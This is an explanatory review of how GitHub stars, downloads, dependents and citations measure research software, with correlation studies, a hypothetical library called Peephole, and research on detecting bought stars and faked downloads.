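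How much a usage figure should count in a grant application depends on what the money is for. Afiaz and colleagues name the cancer programme's sustainment awards and the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative's Essential Open Source Software for Science programme as two of the few sources of funding for maintaining existing research software. If Peephole's owners applied for one of these grants, good evidence that 60 labs relied on the library would be highly relevant, because all 60 would lose something if it stopped working. If the owners wanted money to extend their research programme, the same figure would be evidence only of demand for the software.

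Any figure that brings in money gives people a reason to inflate it. Afiaz and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes a bad one once people treat it as a target. Their example is the h-index, the largest number *h* such that a researcher has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each. As it became popular, the number of co-authors and the share of self-citations rose, and both can raise a researcher's score. Afiaz and colleagues think nobody can avoid the problem entirely, but they recommend reviewing the measures over time and choosing them in advance, based on what the software is meant to achieve. Developers who collect every available number first may report only the ones that look best.

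*Power and sample size for reversible linear mixed models with clustering* describes an attempt to follow this advice for GLIMMPSE, a web tool that helps researchers work out how many participants a study needs. The developers rejected unique downloads as a measure, because people mainly use GLIMMPSE through a website, and chose to look at usage, user satisfaction, citations and financial impact. To measure usage, they counted how often people pressed the "calculate" button in the year to 29 April 2025. Bots probably contributed little to the total, because users had to confirm an e-mail address to log in and the button worked only after they had correctly entered all the details of a study. Each press therefore shows that somebody completed a calculation, which a download doesn't show. It doesn't show that the study went ahead, and a researcher who tried ten designs before choosing one would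 add ten to the count.

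## How stars, downloads, dependents and citations correlate

Across studies, the correlations between stars, downloads, dependents and citations range from almost none to strong, depending on the counts and projects compared. Evaluators often have only one or two of these counts for a project and use them to estimate the rest. Stars are the easiest to look up, so someone might use them to guess how many people install a library, how much other software depends on it or how often papers cite it. This works only if projects with many stars also tend to rank high on the other counts.

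### Why researchers compare ranks

A few projects receive most of the stars and downloads, a pattern statisticians call a heavy-tailed distribution. Koch, Klein and Johns (2024), in *The Fault in Our Stars*, collected download totals for hundreds of thousands of JavaScript packages. The median package had 4,318 downloads, the average was about 10 million, and the maximum was more than 31 billion.

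Heavy tails cause trouble for the most familiar correlation coefficient, Pearson's, which measures how closely the data follow a straight line. A single enormous project can determine the result. Spearman's rank correlation avoids this by replacing each count with the project's position in a ranking. Suppose an evaluator compares Peephole with four other libraries:

| Library | Stars | Downloads | Rank by stars | Rank by downloads | Squared difference in rank |
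|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20,000 | 900,000 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 400 | 2,000 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| Peephole | 300 | 5,000 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 200 | 9,000 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| D | 100 | 12,000 | 5 | 2 | 9 |

When no two projects tie, Spearman's coefficient is 1 − 6*S* / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *S* is the sum of the squared differences and *n* is the number of projects. Here *S* is 20 and *n* is 5, so the coefficient is 1 − 120/120 = 0. The coefficient ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for exactly opposite ones. Pearson's coefficient for the same five libraries is above 0.99, almost entirely because of library A. Among the other four, the libraries with fewer stars have more downloads.

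Squaring a Spearman coefficient shows roughly how much of the variation in one ranking is accounted for by the other. A coefficient of 0.7 corresponds to about half of the variation, and 0.36 to about 13%.

The choice of coefficient matters in real data too. Zerouali, Mens and colleagues studied 175,774 npm packages in *On the Diversity of Software Package Popularity Metrics* (2019). Npm stars, which are separate from GitHub stars, had a correlation with the number of dependents of 0.75 by Pearson's method but only 0.27 by Spearman's. Spearman's method uses only ranks, so it ignores the size of the gap between two packages and can't separate packages with equal counts, such as the 76% that had no npm stars.

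### Stars and downloads of web packages

Security researchers often use stars to choose which software to test, assuming that starred software is important. To check this, Koch and colleagues linked 925,978 packages for web programming languages (PHP, Ruby and JavaScript) to their GitHub repositories. They left out packages with fewer than 1,000 downloads.

They used distance correlation, which measures whether pairs of packages that are far apart in stars also tend to be far apart in downloads. It can detect curved relationships, but it runs only from 0 to 1, so it doesn't show whether downloads rise or fall as stars increase. It also isn't on the same scale as Spearman's coefficient, so a distance correlation of 0.47 doesn't necessarily indicate a stronger relationship than a rank correlation of 0.42.

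Koch and colleagues calculated correlations from samples of 10,000 packages because using every package would have taken too much computing power. The correlation between stars and downloads was 0.47 for PHP, 0.33 for Ruby and 0.14 for JavaScript.

About a quarter of the PHP packages and a fifth of the Ruby packages had relatively many downloads but few stars. Koch and colleagues suspect that many of these are small utilities, which developers install because other software requires them. JavaScript had an unusually large group of packages with many stars and few downloads. A website can load a JavaScript library directly from a content delivery network, and npm doesn't count this as a download.

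Some of the mismatches come from incorrect links between packages and repositories. The npm package for Highcharts, a charting library, had 165 million downloads but appeared to have only 203 stars because its registry entry pointed to a secondary repository instead of the main one, which had 11,683. A Ruby package with 1,953 downloads appeared to have more than 216,000 stars because it listed the repository of React, a popular JavaScript library. The same stars were also counted more than once, because 33,586 of the JavaScript packages shared a repository with at least one other package.

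Koch and colleagues compare their JavaScript result with a coefficient of 0.33 from Zerouali and colleagues. The two figures aren't really comparable, because the 0.33 is a Pearson coefficient based on npm stars.

### Do starred libraries end up on websites?

Downloads are a poor stand-in for users, so Koch and colleagues also looked for libraries in use. They wrote rules to detect 58 JavaScript libraries that run in a visitor's browser, based on telltale file names, characteristic code such as error messages, and commands that work only when a particular library is present. They then tried to visit the home pages of the 100,000 most popular websites and reached about 71% of them.

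The distance correlation with the number of detected deployments was 0.61 for GitHub stars and 0.63 for npm downloads. This is some of the better evidence that such counts reflect use, since detecting the libraries didn't involve GitHub or npm. With only 58 libraries, the difference between the two correlations is too small to justify preferring downloads.

Stars and downloads both track deployment moderately well among the 58 libraries, where their correlation with each other was 0.52, compared with 0.14 across JavaScript as a whole. The 58 libraries were not typical. Each had to run in a browser and contain distinctive code, which excluded server software and, as Koch and colleagues acknowledge, favoured larger and more complex projects.

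Star counts also separate obscure libraries from famous ones better than they rank the famous ones. Nine of the ten libraries that the search never found had 56 stars or fewer. React had nearly four times as many stars as jQuery, an older library for web pages, but the search detected 17,736 deployments of React and 48,755 of jQuery. The search may have missed some deployments because many websites compress their code and remove the parts they don't use.

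A very large difference in stars could help an evaluator judge whether anyone uses a library, but using stars to choose between two well-known libraries would be much riskier.

### Dependents and the most popular packages

Zerouali and colleagues found a Spearman correlation of 0.42 between downloads and dependents on npm. Installing a dependent also installs the package it needs, but some dependents are installed far more often than others. A package with one very popular dependent can therefore have more downloads than a package with a hundred dependents that nobody installs.

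Counts that people generate on the same website correlate more strongly. GitHub stars and forks had a correlation of 0.73 in the npm data, and *Dataset Reuse* reports 0.69 for GitHub repositories that hold data. People who star or fork a project have usually visited its page, so both counts may partly reflect how many visitors the page gets.

For anyone who picks projects from the top of a list, the overlap between lists matters more than the overall correlation coefficient. Zerouali and colleagues compared the 1,000 npm packages with the most dependents with the top 1,000 by five other measures. Only 51 packages were on all six lists. The top 1,000 by a combined score of GitHub stars, forks, pull requests (proposed changes to the code) and problem reports shared just 194 packages with the top 1,000 by dependents.

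### Stars and citations of research papers

When software accompanies a research paper, the paper's citations can be compared with the repository's stars. *What Makes a Popular Academic AI Repository?* (Fan, Xia and colleagues, 2020) found a strong relationship between the two. The researchers started with a public list of papers from five major AI conferences, excluded repositories that the papers' own authors hadn't contributed to, and kept 1,149. In April 2019 they collected star counts from GitHub and citation counts from Google Scholar.

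They then calculated a separate Spearman coefficient for each publication year, because older papers have had longer to collect citations. The coefficients were 0.73 for 2015, 0.70 for 2016 and 0.72 for 2017. They left out papers from 2018 as too recent, so these figures rest on 635 papers, 503 of them from 2017.

Alrashedy and Binjahlan (2023), in *How do Software Engineering Researchers Use GitHub?*, found a much weaker correlation between stars and citations, with a Spearman coefficient of about 0.17. They searched about 10,000 software engineering papers for GitHub links and identified 309 links to repositories that the papers' authors had released. Both studies used the same kind of coefficient, so most of the gap must have another cause.

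The difference between the two samples may come from their fields. AI researchers often build new models on code from earlier papers, so the people who star a repository may also be the ones who later cite the paper. Software engineering tools may have a different audience. Alrashedy and Binjahlan looked at who had forked the ten most-forked repositories, and most of these people didn't appear to hold academic jobs. A developer who finds a tool useful but never writes a paper can add a star but not a citation. This explanation is plausible, but the samples differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of field. Also, 72% of the 1,149 AI papers that Fan and colleagues sampled came from three computer vision conferences, so the result may not carry over to interpretability research, much of which appears on forums.

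**Publication year.** Alrashedy and Binjahlan don't report grouping papers by year when calculating the 0.17 correlation, and pooling years can hide a strong relationship. Suppose three papers from 2014 have 100, 80 and 60 citations and 6, 4 and 2 stars, while three from 2019 have 30, 20 and 10 citations and 60, 40 and 20 stars. Within each year, ranking the papers by citations or by stars gives the same order. But the rank correlation across all six is −0.54, because the older papers have more citations and the newer ones have more stars. Pooling can also exaggerate a relationship if older papers have more of both. Alrashedy and Binjahlan plotted median citations by year, and papers with more popular tools often had more citations. That suggests a relationship within years but doesn't show whether the correlation would be close to 0.7.

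Differences in how many stars the projects had probably explain much of the difference in results. Only 178 of the 1,149 AI repositories had fewer than 10 stars. In the software engineering sample, the median was between 1 and 8 stars at every conference and journal, so at least half the repositories at each had fewer than 10. The difference between two stars and four could easily come from a couple of colleagues, so ranking hundreds of such projects adds a lot of noise. The software engineering sample also mixed tools with datasets and replication packages, which contain the material needed to repeat a study. Replication packages had a median of one star and a maximum of four, but some of them may well belong to highly cited papers.

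Limiting a study to very popular projects can also weaken a correlation. Zerouali and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 between stars and forks, while an earlier study found 0.558. They attribute the difference to the choice of projects, because the earlier study covered only the 5,000 most-starred repositories on GitHub.

A paper from a famous laboratory gets many readers, some of whom star the code and some of whom cite the paper, so the two counts could rise together even if few people ever ran the code. Fan and colleagues didn't test this. They deliberately left out characteristics that authors can't easily change, such as whether an organisation or an individual owned the repository, so their analysis can't separate the effect of useful code from the effect of a well-known name. Fame could make the correlation stronger in AI than in software engineering if well-known laboratories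 mattered more in AI, but neither study measured that.

Real use can also raise both stars and citations. Alrashedy and Binjahlan describe GumTree, a tool published in 2014 that had 494 stars and whose paper had 320 citations. Several later research projects built on it, and researchers who used another group's tool usually cited its paper instead of linking to the code. The correlation probably reflects both real use, as with GumTree, and fame, in unknown proportions.

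Recalculating the software engineering coefficient within each year, using only tools with at least 10 stars, could narrow down the explanations. A result close to 0.7 would suggest that the field matters little, while one still near 0.2 would make the different audiences a more likely explanation.

### Dependents of scientific software

Mockus's 2026 study, which linked public code to scientific papers, is one of the few to compare stars, dependents and citations for research software. It started with 18,247 scientific repositories, of which only 2,025 had any dependents. Among these, the Spearman correlation between stars and dependents was 0.36. Only 10 repositories ranked in the top 50 on both measures.

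| Repository | What it is | Stars | Dependents |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | Machine-learning library | 56,634 | 12,864 |
| circl | Cryptography library | 150 | 9,459 |
| einops | Library for rearranging arrays of numbers | 2,381 | 1,567 |
| TensorFlow.js | Machine-learning library for JavaScript | 25,422 | 790 |

TensorFlow.js had about 170 times as many stars as circl, but circl had about 12 times as many dependents. A funder who used stars to find software that needed maintenance would probably overlook circl, although its failure could affect thousands of projects.

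Circl's importance to science is much less certain, because the 9,459 dependents that Mockus counted may not be scientific. A science funder would want to know how many of them belong to scientists.

The correlation between dependents and citations was weaker and varied with how Mockus matched repositories to papers. The coefficient was 0.05 across only 137 cases when he used papers that mention a repository, and 0.13 across 1,067 cases when he used the DOIs (permanent identifiers for publications) that repositories list for themselves.

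Both estimates of the correlation, 0.05 and 0.13, are positive, so Mockus overstates the conflict between them by saying that the correlation's sign and certainty depend on the matching method. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.05 estimate runs from −0.11 to 0.20, which includes 0.13. A sample of 137 was too small to distinguish a weak relationship from none.

Later in the same paper, he adds links from a large collection of biomedical articles, which raises the number of cases from 137 to 441. The coefficient rises to 0.14, and he concludes that the earlier result reflected a shortage of data. For 473 repositories with papers in the *Journal of Open Source Software*, the coefficient was 0.35. Every paper in that journal describes a particular piece of software, so there is little doubt about which repository it belongs to. Poor matching may therefore hide part of the relationship in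 other samples. People may also cite software more consistently when it has its own paper.

More data won't necessarily solve the matching problem. Most of Mockus's original links came from abstracts, reference lists and web pages about papers, but researchers usually name their software in the methods section. To test the effect of missing links, he randomly discarded up to 70% of the counts, and the 0.13 hardly changed. He says this test can't rule out bias from links that are missing for a systematic reason. If papers in some fields tend to mention tools only in their methods sections, adding more papers would still leave those fields underrepresented.

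### Essential packages that papers hardly mention

In *Biomedical open source software*, Brown, Druskat and colleagues (2024) looked for packages that research depends on but researchers rarely name. They started with the software mentioned in 2.4 million biomedical papers and looked up the packages it needed, then the packages those needed, and so on. This gave them a network of papers and packages from PyPI and two collections of software for R, a statistics language.

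They scored each package by its Katz centrality. A package gains points whenever a paper mentions it or another package depends on it, and dependents with high scores add more points. A package that no paper mentions can therefore still score highly if important packages depend on it.

Isoband, an R package for calculating contour lines, had no mentions in the papers but ranked above 99% of packages on centrality. Two other R packages, vctrs and withr, had the same score and two mentions each. The Python packages tifffile and requests had four and seven mentions respectively, yet both ranked above about 94% of packages.

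Scientists probably leave these packages out because they don't know they are using them, not because they think them unimportant. Someone who makes a chart with ggplot2, a popular R plotting package that the papers mentioned 14,441 times, may never learn that it uses isoband to calculate contours. Across the network, 14% of the PyPI packages had no mentions and appeared only because other packages needed them. Conversely, GSVA, a package for analysing gene activity, had 2,937 mentions but below-average centrality because little other software builds on it.

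The exact ranking is less reliable than the general pattern. When Brown and colleagues recalculated centrality with more weight on highly cited papers, their list of the 12 most central but rarely mentioned packages changed completely, and isoband, vctrs and withr all dropped off it.

The data also wrongly linked thousands of mentions of TopHat, a program for analysing genetic sequences, to a Python package of the same name for building multiplayer mobile apps. The network excludes most software written in C and Fortran, including numerical libraries that many Python and R packages rely on. The study was designed to find the least visible software in science, but it probably misses some of it.

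### Mentions that never become citations

Researchers often don't formally cite even the software they know they are using. Howison and Bullard examined biology articles for *Software in the scientific literature* and found that only 31% to 43% of software mentions involved a formal citation. Informal mentions were common even in high-impact journals.

The articles date from 2000 to 2010, but the problem persists. *Understanding progress in software citation* automatically extracted 295,609 software mentions from a collection of mostly recent papers on COVID-19 and related viruses. About half gave only the software's name, without a version, publisher or web address. In a manually checked sample, only about 5% of the extracted mentions were false.

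Developers can influence how often people cite their software. According to the same paper, only 18% of the packages in Howison and Bullard's sample included a request for citation, but 68% of the mentions of the packages that did followed the request. If Peephole's owners add a line to their documentation asking users to cite their paper, its citations may rise even if no more people use it. Comparing Peephole's citations with those of a library without such a request would be unfair to the other library.

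Citations of one package can also be split among several items. Mockus summarises research which found that authors cited more than ten different publications or other items for lme4, a statistics package for R. Counting citations of any one item would capture only about half of the total.

Weak correlations between dependents and citations could therefore mean that the two reflect different kinds of importance, or that they reflect similar kinds but too many citations are missing for the relationship to show. The higher coefficient for the *Journal of Open Source Software* suggests that missing and mismatched citations explain at least some of the weakness. Better citation habits probably wouldn't remove it entirely, because people can't cite software they don't know they are using, as with isoband.

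### What agreement between two counts can validate

When two counts correlate strongly, an evaluator can use one as a rough substitute for the other across a large group of similar projects, but the correlation is less useful for judging a single project. With a coefficient of 0.7, about half the variation in citation ranks is unexplained, so a paper with many stars may still have few citations. Unusual combinations of counts can also reveal errors, as when Highcharts's low star count revealed a link to the wrong repository.

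A correlation between two popularity measures doesn't show that either one measures quality. Suppose a well-known researcher recommends the library Peephole, and nobody has noticed that its main method gives misleading results. As people star it, install it, build projects on it and cite its paper, its counts all rise together, as they would for a good library.

Counts that disagree can still be useful. Circl's few stars and many dependents are both accurate, but the stars reflect its visibility and the dependents reflect its importance to other software. Averaging them would produce a middling score that described neither.

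To find out whether a count indicates quality, one has to compare it with a separate measure of quality. The website search by Koch and colleagues went outside GitHub and npm, but it still measured use. *Sustained software development, not number of citations or journal choice* compared accuracy and speed rankings for 498 bioinformatics tools with their citations and their records of development on GitHub. The rankings came from 68 published benchmark studies that tested competing tools on the same tasks, chosen partly because their authors were reasonably neutral about which tool came out best. Sustained development was a sign of accurate software, but the number of citations was not.

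## How fake and purchased stars are detected, and what they achieve

Anyone can buy stars, for as little as $10 per hundred, and they are included in the total on a project's page like any others. An evaluator who relies on a star count therefore can't assume that people gave the stars freely. Researchers have found millions of suspected fake stars by studying the accounts that gave them. Their methods give a fair idea of how big the problem is but are much weaker as proof that a particular project cheated.

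### The market for stars

Sellers offer stars in batches on their own websites, in messaging apps and on shopping sites. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) lists seven sellers found through Google in July 2024. Prices ran from $0.10 to $1.62 per star, with minimum orders of 20 to 100 stars. One seller promised instant delivery, and the slowest asked for up to 30 days.

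Other people trade stars. *Understanding Promotion-as-a-Service on GitHub* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2020) describes GitStar, a website where members star one another's repositories and can see who still owes a star in return. The researchers also joined chat groups for trading stars, the largest of which had more than 1,020 members. Companies sometimes offer gifts instead. SK Telecom, a Korean mobile operator, reportedly gave free drinks to people who starred a particular repository.

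The reported motives are mostly commercial or criminal. Startups want to impress investors, some of whom treat stars as a sign that a product is viable, and criminals want their malware to look like popular software. Job seekers also have a reason to buy stars. Du and colleagues found that many software job advertisements on Zhaopin, a Chinese recruitment site, required a minimum number of stars, most commonly at least 100 on one repository. Sellers quoted them $0.40 per star, so 100 stars would cost an applicant $40. A researcher who mentions stars in a job or grant application has a similar incentive.

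GitHub's *Acceptable Use Policies* prohibit fake accounts, automated starring, markets that spread inauthentic activity, and gifts or tokens in return for such activity. GitHub's *Disrupting the Experience of Other Users* also prohibits starring many repositories in a short time.

He and colleagues call a star fake if someone bought it, exchanged it or offered a reward for it. This definition leaves out stars given as favours. If Peephole's owners asked everyone in their lab to star the library, nobody would have paid for the stars, but they would be weak evidence of outside interest.

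### An early detector trained on bought stars

Du and colleagues set up a honeypot repository with nothing useful in it and bought 1,023 stars and forks from ten sellers. Because they never advertised the repository, they could assume that every account that starred or forked it worked for a seller. They then trained a classifier to distinguish these accounts from 1,550 genuine users, based on features such as how much of an account's activity was starring and how quickly one action followed another. The classifier flagged 63,872 accounts that were active between 2015 and 2019. GitHub had banned only 4.19% of the 28,258 flagged accounts they checked.

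The number of flagged accounts may be too high. The genuine users in the training data had contributed code or useful problem reports to popular projects, so the classifier had few examples of genuine users who mostly star repositories. It also sorted more than 14 million accounts. Wrongly flagging just 0.2% of them would add about 28,000 accounts, nearly half of all those flagged.

### How StarScout flags a star

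StarScout, a tool built by He and colleagues, searches a public archive of GitHub activity for two patterns that sellers find hard to avoid. A seller has to deliver on time, and must either create new accounts for the job or reuse old ones. The researchers built the tool instead of buying stars because they didn't want to fund the sellers.

New accounts tend to leave what He and colleagues call the low-activity signature: the account has starred exactly one repository and done at most one other thing, in the same repository on the same day. Ana would match if she had joined GitHub just to star Peephole and never returned. To reduce such mistakes, StarScout ignores these accounts unless at least 50 of them have starred the same repository, since sellers often have a minimum order of 50.

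Reused accounts tend to leave the lockstep signature, in which the same group of accounts stars one repository after another at around the same time. He and colleagues counted a group as a match if it contained at least 50 accounts (*n*) and 10 repositories (*m*), and if each repository received stars from at least 25 of the accounts (ρ*n*, with ρ set to one half) within a 30-day period (Δ*t*), though this period could differ between repositories.

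A smaller example uses four accounts and three repositories, with the same fraction and time window, so each repository needs stars from two of the accounts within 30 days.

| | Repository X | Repository Y | Repository Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account 1 | 3 March | 2 May | – |
| Account 2 | 9 March | – | 11 June |
| Account 3 | – | 20 May | 15 June |
| Account 4 | 28 June | 4 May | – |

All three repositories qualify, although no account starred all of them at about the same time as the other accounts. If account 2 had waited until 9 April to star repository X, no two of X's stars would be within 30 days of each other. Only two repositories would then qualify, so StarScout would flag nothing.

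Finding the largest groups exactly would take far too much computation on a graph of 326 million stars. StarScout therefore uses CopyCatch, an algorithm that Facebook has used to catch fake Likes. CopyCatch starts from a few repositories and repeatedly adjusts the time window and the group of accounts to find a better match. The method is fast but can miss groups.

StarScout probably also misses most stars that people give in return for gifts. Someone who stars a repository for a free drink uses their own account and has no reason to star nine other repositories that the same group of people also starred.

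### Separating buyers from cover

Sellers' accounts also star repositories that nobody paid them to star, so that they look like ordinary users. A star from one of these accounts therefore does not show that the repository's owner bought it. Du and colleagues had paid for one account that starred eight repositories, including projects from Facebook and Alibaba, in under two and a half minutes.

StarScout therefore treats a repository as having run a campaign only if, in at least one month, the repository gained more than 50 flagged stars and these made up more than half of that month's total. Flagged stars must also make up more than 10% of all the stars the repository has ever received.

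Suppose Peephole has 300 stars, including 100 gained in March, and StarScout flags 80 of the March stars. They make up 80% of the month's stars and 27% of the total, so Peephole counts as having run a campaign. A famous library with 40,000 stars, 2,000 of them flagged, doesn't, because only 5% of its stars are flagged. The filter can also miss large projects that bought stars. A repository with 60,000 stars could have bought 5,000 of them without reaching the 10% limit.

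### How many fake stars StarScout found

Between July 2019 and December 2024, StarScout flagged 6.0 million stars in 26,254 repositories. After the filter, 3.81 million of those stars remained, from campaigns involving 18,617 repositories and about 301,000 accounts, an average of roughly 205 stars per repository. Computing's *Fake GitHub stars are being used to inflate malicious repositories* gives lower figures of 3.1 million stars and 15,835 repositories because it reports an earlier version of the study.

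Fake star campaigns became more common from 2022 and surged in 2024. They peaked in July 2024, when 16.66% of the repositories that gained at least 50 stars that month had campaigns. Yet fake stars made up no more than about 1% of all stars in any month, because campaigns are usually small and famous projects receive large numbers of genuine stars. Fake stars are therefore much more likely to distort a comparison between two repositories with a few hundred stars each than one between two famous libraries.

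Most of the repositories with fake-star campaigns seem to have been malware or spam, and 84% were active for less than ten days, so someone evaluating research would not have come across them. The 16.66% figure is therefore not the probability that a small research library bought its stars.

### How much a flag proves

No complete list of fake stars exists, so He and colleagues tested StarScout on the Stargazer Ghost Network, a malware campaign that used fake stars and had already been exposed by security researchers. StarScout found 688 of the network's 847 repositories (81%) and 76% of its accounts. It may do worse against sellers who take more care to look genuine.

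He and colleagues also checked how many of the flagged repositories had disappeared from GitHub by January 2025, since GitHub takes down fraudulent projects. About 90% of the repositories with campaigns were gone, compared with 5% of a random sample of repositories with at least 50 stars. This result depended on the filter, since only 14% of all repositories with low-activity stars were gone, compared with 79% of those that passed the filter.

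The high rate of disappearance is good evidence that StarScout finds fraudulent repositories. It is weaker evidence that their stars were fake, because GitHub removes malware whether or not anyone bought stars for it. It also doesn't provide evidence about the 1,783 repositories that survived, which are the ones an evaluator might be considering.

False accusations are probably concentrated among the flagged repositories that are still online. Nobody knows StarScout's true accuracy, but He and colleagues point out that even if it were right about 99% of repositories, about 180 on its list would be wrongly flagged. If wrongly flagged repositories disappear at the ordinary rate of 5%, nearly all of them would still be online, and they would make up about 10% of the flagged repositories that remain. If StarScout were right about 97%, they would make up about 30%.

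The owner of a repository with fake stars may not have bought them. For their experiment, Shen and Sood bought 50 stars for each of 25 repositories without asking the owners or telling them afterwards. A rival who wanted to embarrass Peephole's owners could do the same.

Researchers in a close-knit field might also produce a lockstep signature without buying stars. Suppose 120 interpretability researchers read the same newsletter, which recommends ten new tools over six months, and 60 of them star each tool within a month of reading about it. This could satisfy all four parameters. If few other people noticed one of the tools, its 60 stars would also pass the filter. Earlier research on social networks suggests that lockstep behaviour rarely arises naturally, but neither test of StarScout covered small specialist communities.

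For similar reasons, He and colleagues name only repositories that are obviously malicious. They also warn that StarScout's evidence alone doesn't justify taking down a repository or an account.

### AI projects and research code

Many of the repositories that had disappeared had names suggesting pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots. He and colleagues infer that most were malware in disguise. Among the repositories that remained, they examined those that had appeared on GitHub's Trending page, those with linked packages, and a random sample of 299 others.

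Spam and phishing made up 22.6% of this combined group. AI was the largest category that didn't appear malicious, at 16.6%, and many of the AI repositories belonged to academic papers or startup products. However, the combined group contains too many trending and packaged projects to represent all the survivors. In the random sample, tutorials and demonstrations, some of them also about AI, made up 20.4%, and the AI category made up 15.1%.

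These percentages don't show that AI projects are especially likely to buy stars. AI is popular on GitHub, so it would probably be a large category in any sample, and the comparison would require knowing its share of ordinary repositories. He and colleagues also don't give a separate figure for academic papers. We can conclude only that some research repositories have star histories that look like campaigns.

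No detection study names an AI safety or interpretability project as a suspect or gives evidence that one has bought stars. This doesn't rule out such purchases, since He and colleagues withheld the names of the surviving projects that weren't malicious, but it leaves no basis for suspecting any particular project.

Few of the repositories with campaigns had published software in a package registry. He and colleagues found 738 packages linked to 229 of the repositories. The median package had 380 stars, and 70% had no dependent packages. A lack of dependents is also normal for honest research software. About 89% of the scientific repositories in Mockus's sample had none, so an evaluator shouldn't treat many stars and no dependents as a sign of fraud.

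### When popularity looks like fraud

A project that suddenly becomes famous can show some of the same warning signs as one that buys stars. Zhang, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Adoption and Ecosystem Health*, studied 15 popular frameworks for building AI agents, none of which is a safety project. They flagged a star as anomalous if at least two of three things were true: the account was no more than a week old, its profile was empty, or the repository gained at least 50 stars in the same hour.

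By this rule, Zhang and colleagues flagged 30,655 (16.8%) of the 182,405 stars given to AutoGPT, an early AI agent, as anomalous. But AutoGPT went viral in April 2023. About 28% of its stars came from accounts with empty profiles, and 61% arrived during these busy hours. If such accounts were equally common at busy and quiet times, the two signals would coincide by chance for about 30,600 stars. The number flagged is therefore what one would expect from real people, some of whom had never filled in their profiles.

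The figures for Langflow, a tool for building AI applications with little coding, are harder to explain this way. About 27% of its stars came from accounts no more than a week old, and few came during busy hours. Some sellers use new accounts, but a tool like this may also attract people who have never needed a GitHub account before. Zhang and colleagues are careful to call the stars anomalous rather than fake.

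They are less careful about what counts as a normal rate. They treat anything below 5% as background noise, citing the 5.03% baseline from He and colleagues. That figure is the percentage of ordinary repositories that had disappeared from GitHub, so it doesn't measure how many ordinary stars look suspicious.

In *Weaponizing the Commons*, Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) made StarScout part of a larger system that detects eight kinds of abuse on GitHub. The system scored at least 89% on every measure, but only on a balanced set of 392 abusive and legitimate cases. Abuse is much rarer on GitHub as a whole, so a larger share of the system's alarms would be false there.

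False co-author credits could be more misleading than fake stars. Anyone can list a well-known developer as the co-author of a change by adding that person's e-mail address, and GitHub doesn't notify the developer. A few changes that appeared to come from a respected interpretability researcher might impress an evaluator more than several hundred stars would.

### What GitHub does about it

GitHub removes fake stars. Shen and Sood bought stars for a set of repositories, and the median count was about 70 just after the purchase and 22 at a later check. That drop nearly matches the 50 stars they bought. An evaluator who looks at a repository today may therefore see a more accurate count than an investor saw during the campaign.

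GitHub's enforcement is uneven, though. He and colleagues found malicious repositories that had lost all their stars but were still available to download, and they suspect that GitHub doesn't link its removal of fake accounts to its search for malware. Techzine, a technology news site, reported that GitHub had removed the repositories and accounts that StarScout identified in July 2024. He and colleagues describe a more limited effort. They reported 130 phishing repositories, all of which were gone by August 2025, but didn't report repositories just for having suspected fake stars, because some might be innocent.

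The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter about software engineering, expects fake stars to become more expensive as GitHub suspends more accounts. The prices reported so far don't show an increase. In a study published in 2020, Du and colleagues were quoted $0.40 per star, while three of the seven sellers that He and colleagues found in 2024 charged $0.12 or less. The comparison is rough because the sellers and markets differed, but stars remain cheap.

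### Whether bought stars attract real ones

Buyers often hope that fake stars will attract real ones, partly by raising a repository in GitHub's rankings. Only 78 of the 18,617 repositories with fake-star campaigns appeared in an archive of GitHub's Trending page, although the archive covered just five programming languages.

To estimate the effect, He and colleagues counted the real and fake stars that repositories with suspected campaigns gained each month, then used a regression to see how well the earlier counts predicted new real stars. The fixed-effects version compares each repository with itself over time, which controls for lasting differences between repositories, such as having a famous owner. It also controls for changes that affected all the repositories in the same month.

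| When the repository gained the earlier stars | Coefficient for real stars | Coefficient for fake stars |
|---|---|---|
| One month before | 0.364 | 0.074 |
| Two months before | 0.148 | 0.029 |
| All months before that | 0.097 | −0.045 |

Because the model uses logarithms, its coefficients relate percentage changes. A 1% increase in real stars in one month goes with a 0.364% increase in new real stars the next month. Doubling the real stars goes with an increase of about 29%, and doubling the fake ones with an increase of about 5%. If Peephole normally gained 20 real stars a month, a 5% increase would be one more star.

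Doubling the number of older fake stars is associated with about 3% fewer new real stars, and He and colleagues conclude that fake stars become a liability after two months. The size of the short-term advantage of real stars over fake ones is less certain. It is about fivefold with fixed effects, but nearly ninefold in a version of the model that relies partly on differences between repositories.

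None of this establishes that stars cause other stars. A useful library may gain real stars every month because people keep finding it useful, even if none of them looks at the count. An owner who buys stars for a launch probably also posts about the launch, and the posts could bring in real stars the following month. The negative coefficient could arise if owners usually buy stars when interest in their projects is already fading. He and colleagues accept that unmeasured causes could explain their results. They also say that most of the repositories' histories were too short for a Granger test, which checks whether one series of numbers helps to predict another.

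Errors in detection could produce a similar pattern. When StarScout misses some of a seller's accounts, the model counts their stars as real. If the seller delivers an order over two months, the missed stars in the second month would look like genuine interest prompted by the fake stars in the first.

Shen and Sood's experiment avoids most of these problems because they chose at random which repositories would receive stars. They found no evidence that the added stars attracted others, though they don't publish the figures for this check. With only 100 treated repositories, they could easily have missed an effect as small as one extra star a month, so their result doesn't contradict the regression. Together, the two studies suggest that a few dozen bought stars achieve very little.

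Shen and Sood cite field experiments on websites such as Kickstarter and Wikipedia in which small early endorsements made later success more likely. In another experiment, on a news-sharing site, fake upvotes raised the later ratings of posts, except those about information technology. Shen and Sood suggest that developers are less easily swayed because a bad choice of package can break their own software.

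That protection may weaken as coding agents choose more of the packages. Shen and Sood propose testing whether star counts affect agents' choices by offering them the same packages with different counts.

### Fake forks, downloads and dependents

Sellers also offer forks, which Du and colleagues could buy for $0.50 each. About 7% of the accounts in the campaigns StarScout found did almost nothing but star and fork repositories, and He and colleagues believe these accounts belong to merchants who sell both.

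People can fake downloads without using a seller. Shen and Sood's script downloaded each of 4,823 packages 100 times, bypassing the cache so that PyPI recorded every request. Their filter excluded mirrors and other known bots but counted the script's downloads as human. Unlike stars, which GitHub can remove, the fake downloads are permanent because nobody can alter PyPI's past download logs.

The median treated package stayed 72 to 75 downloads ahead of the median untreated one for four months, with no sign that the fake downloads attracted real ones. The results for average downloads were too uncertain to be useful, because a few very popular packages dominated the averages.

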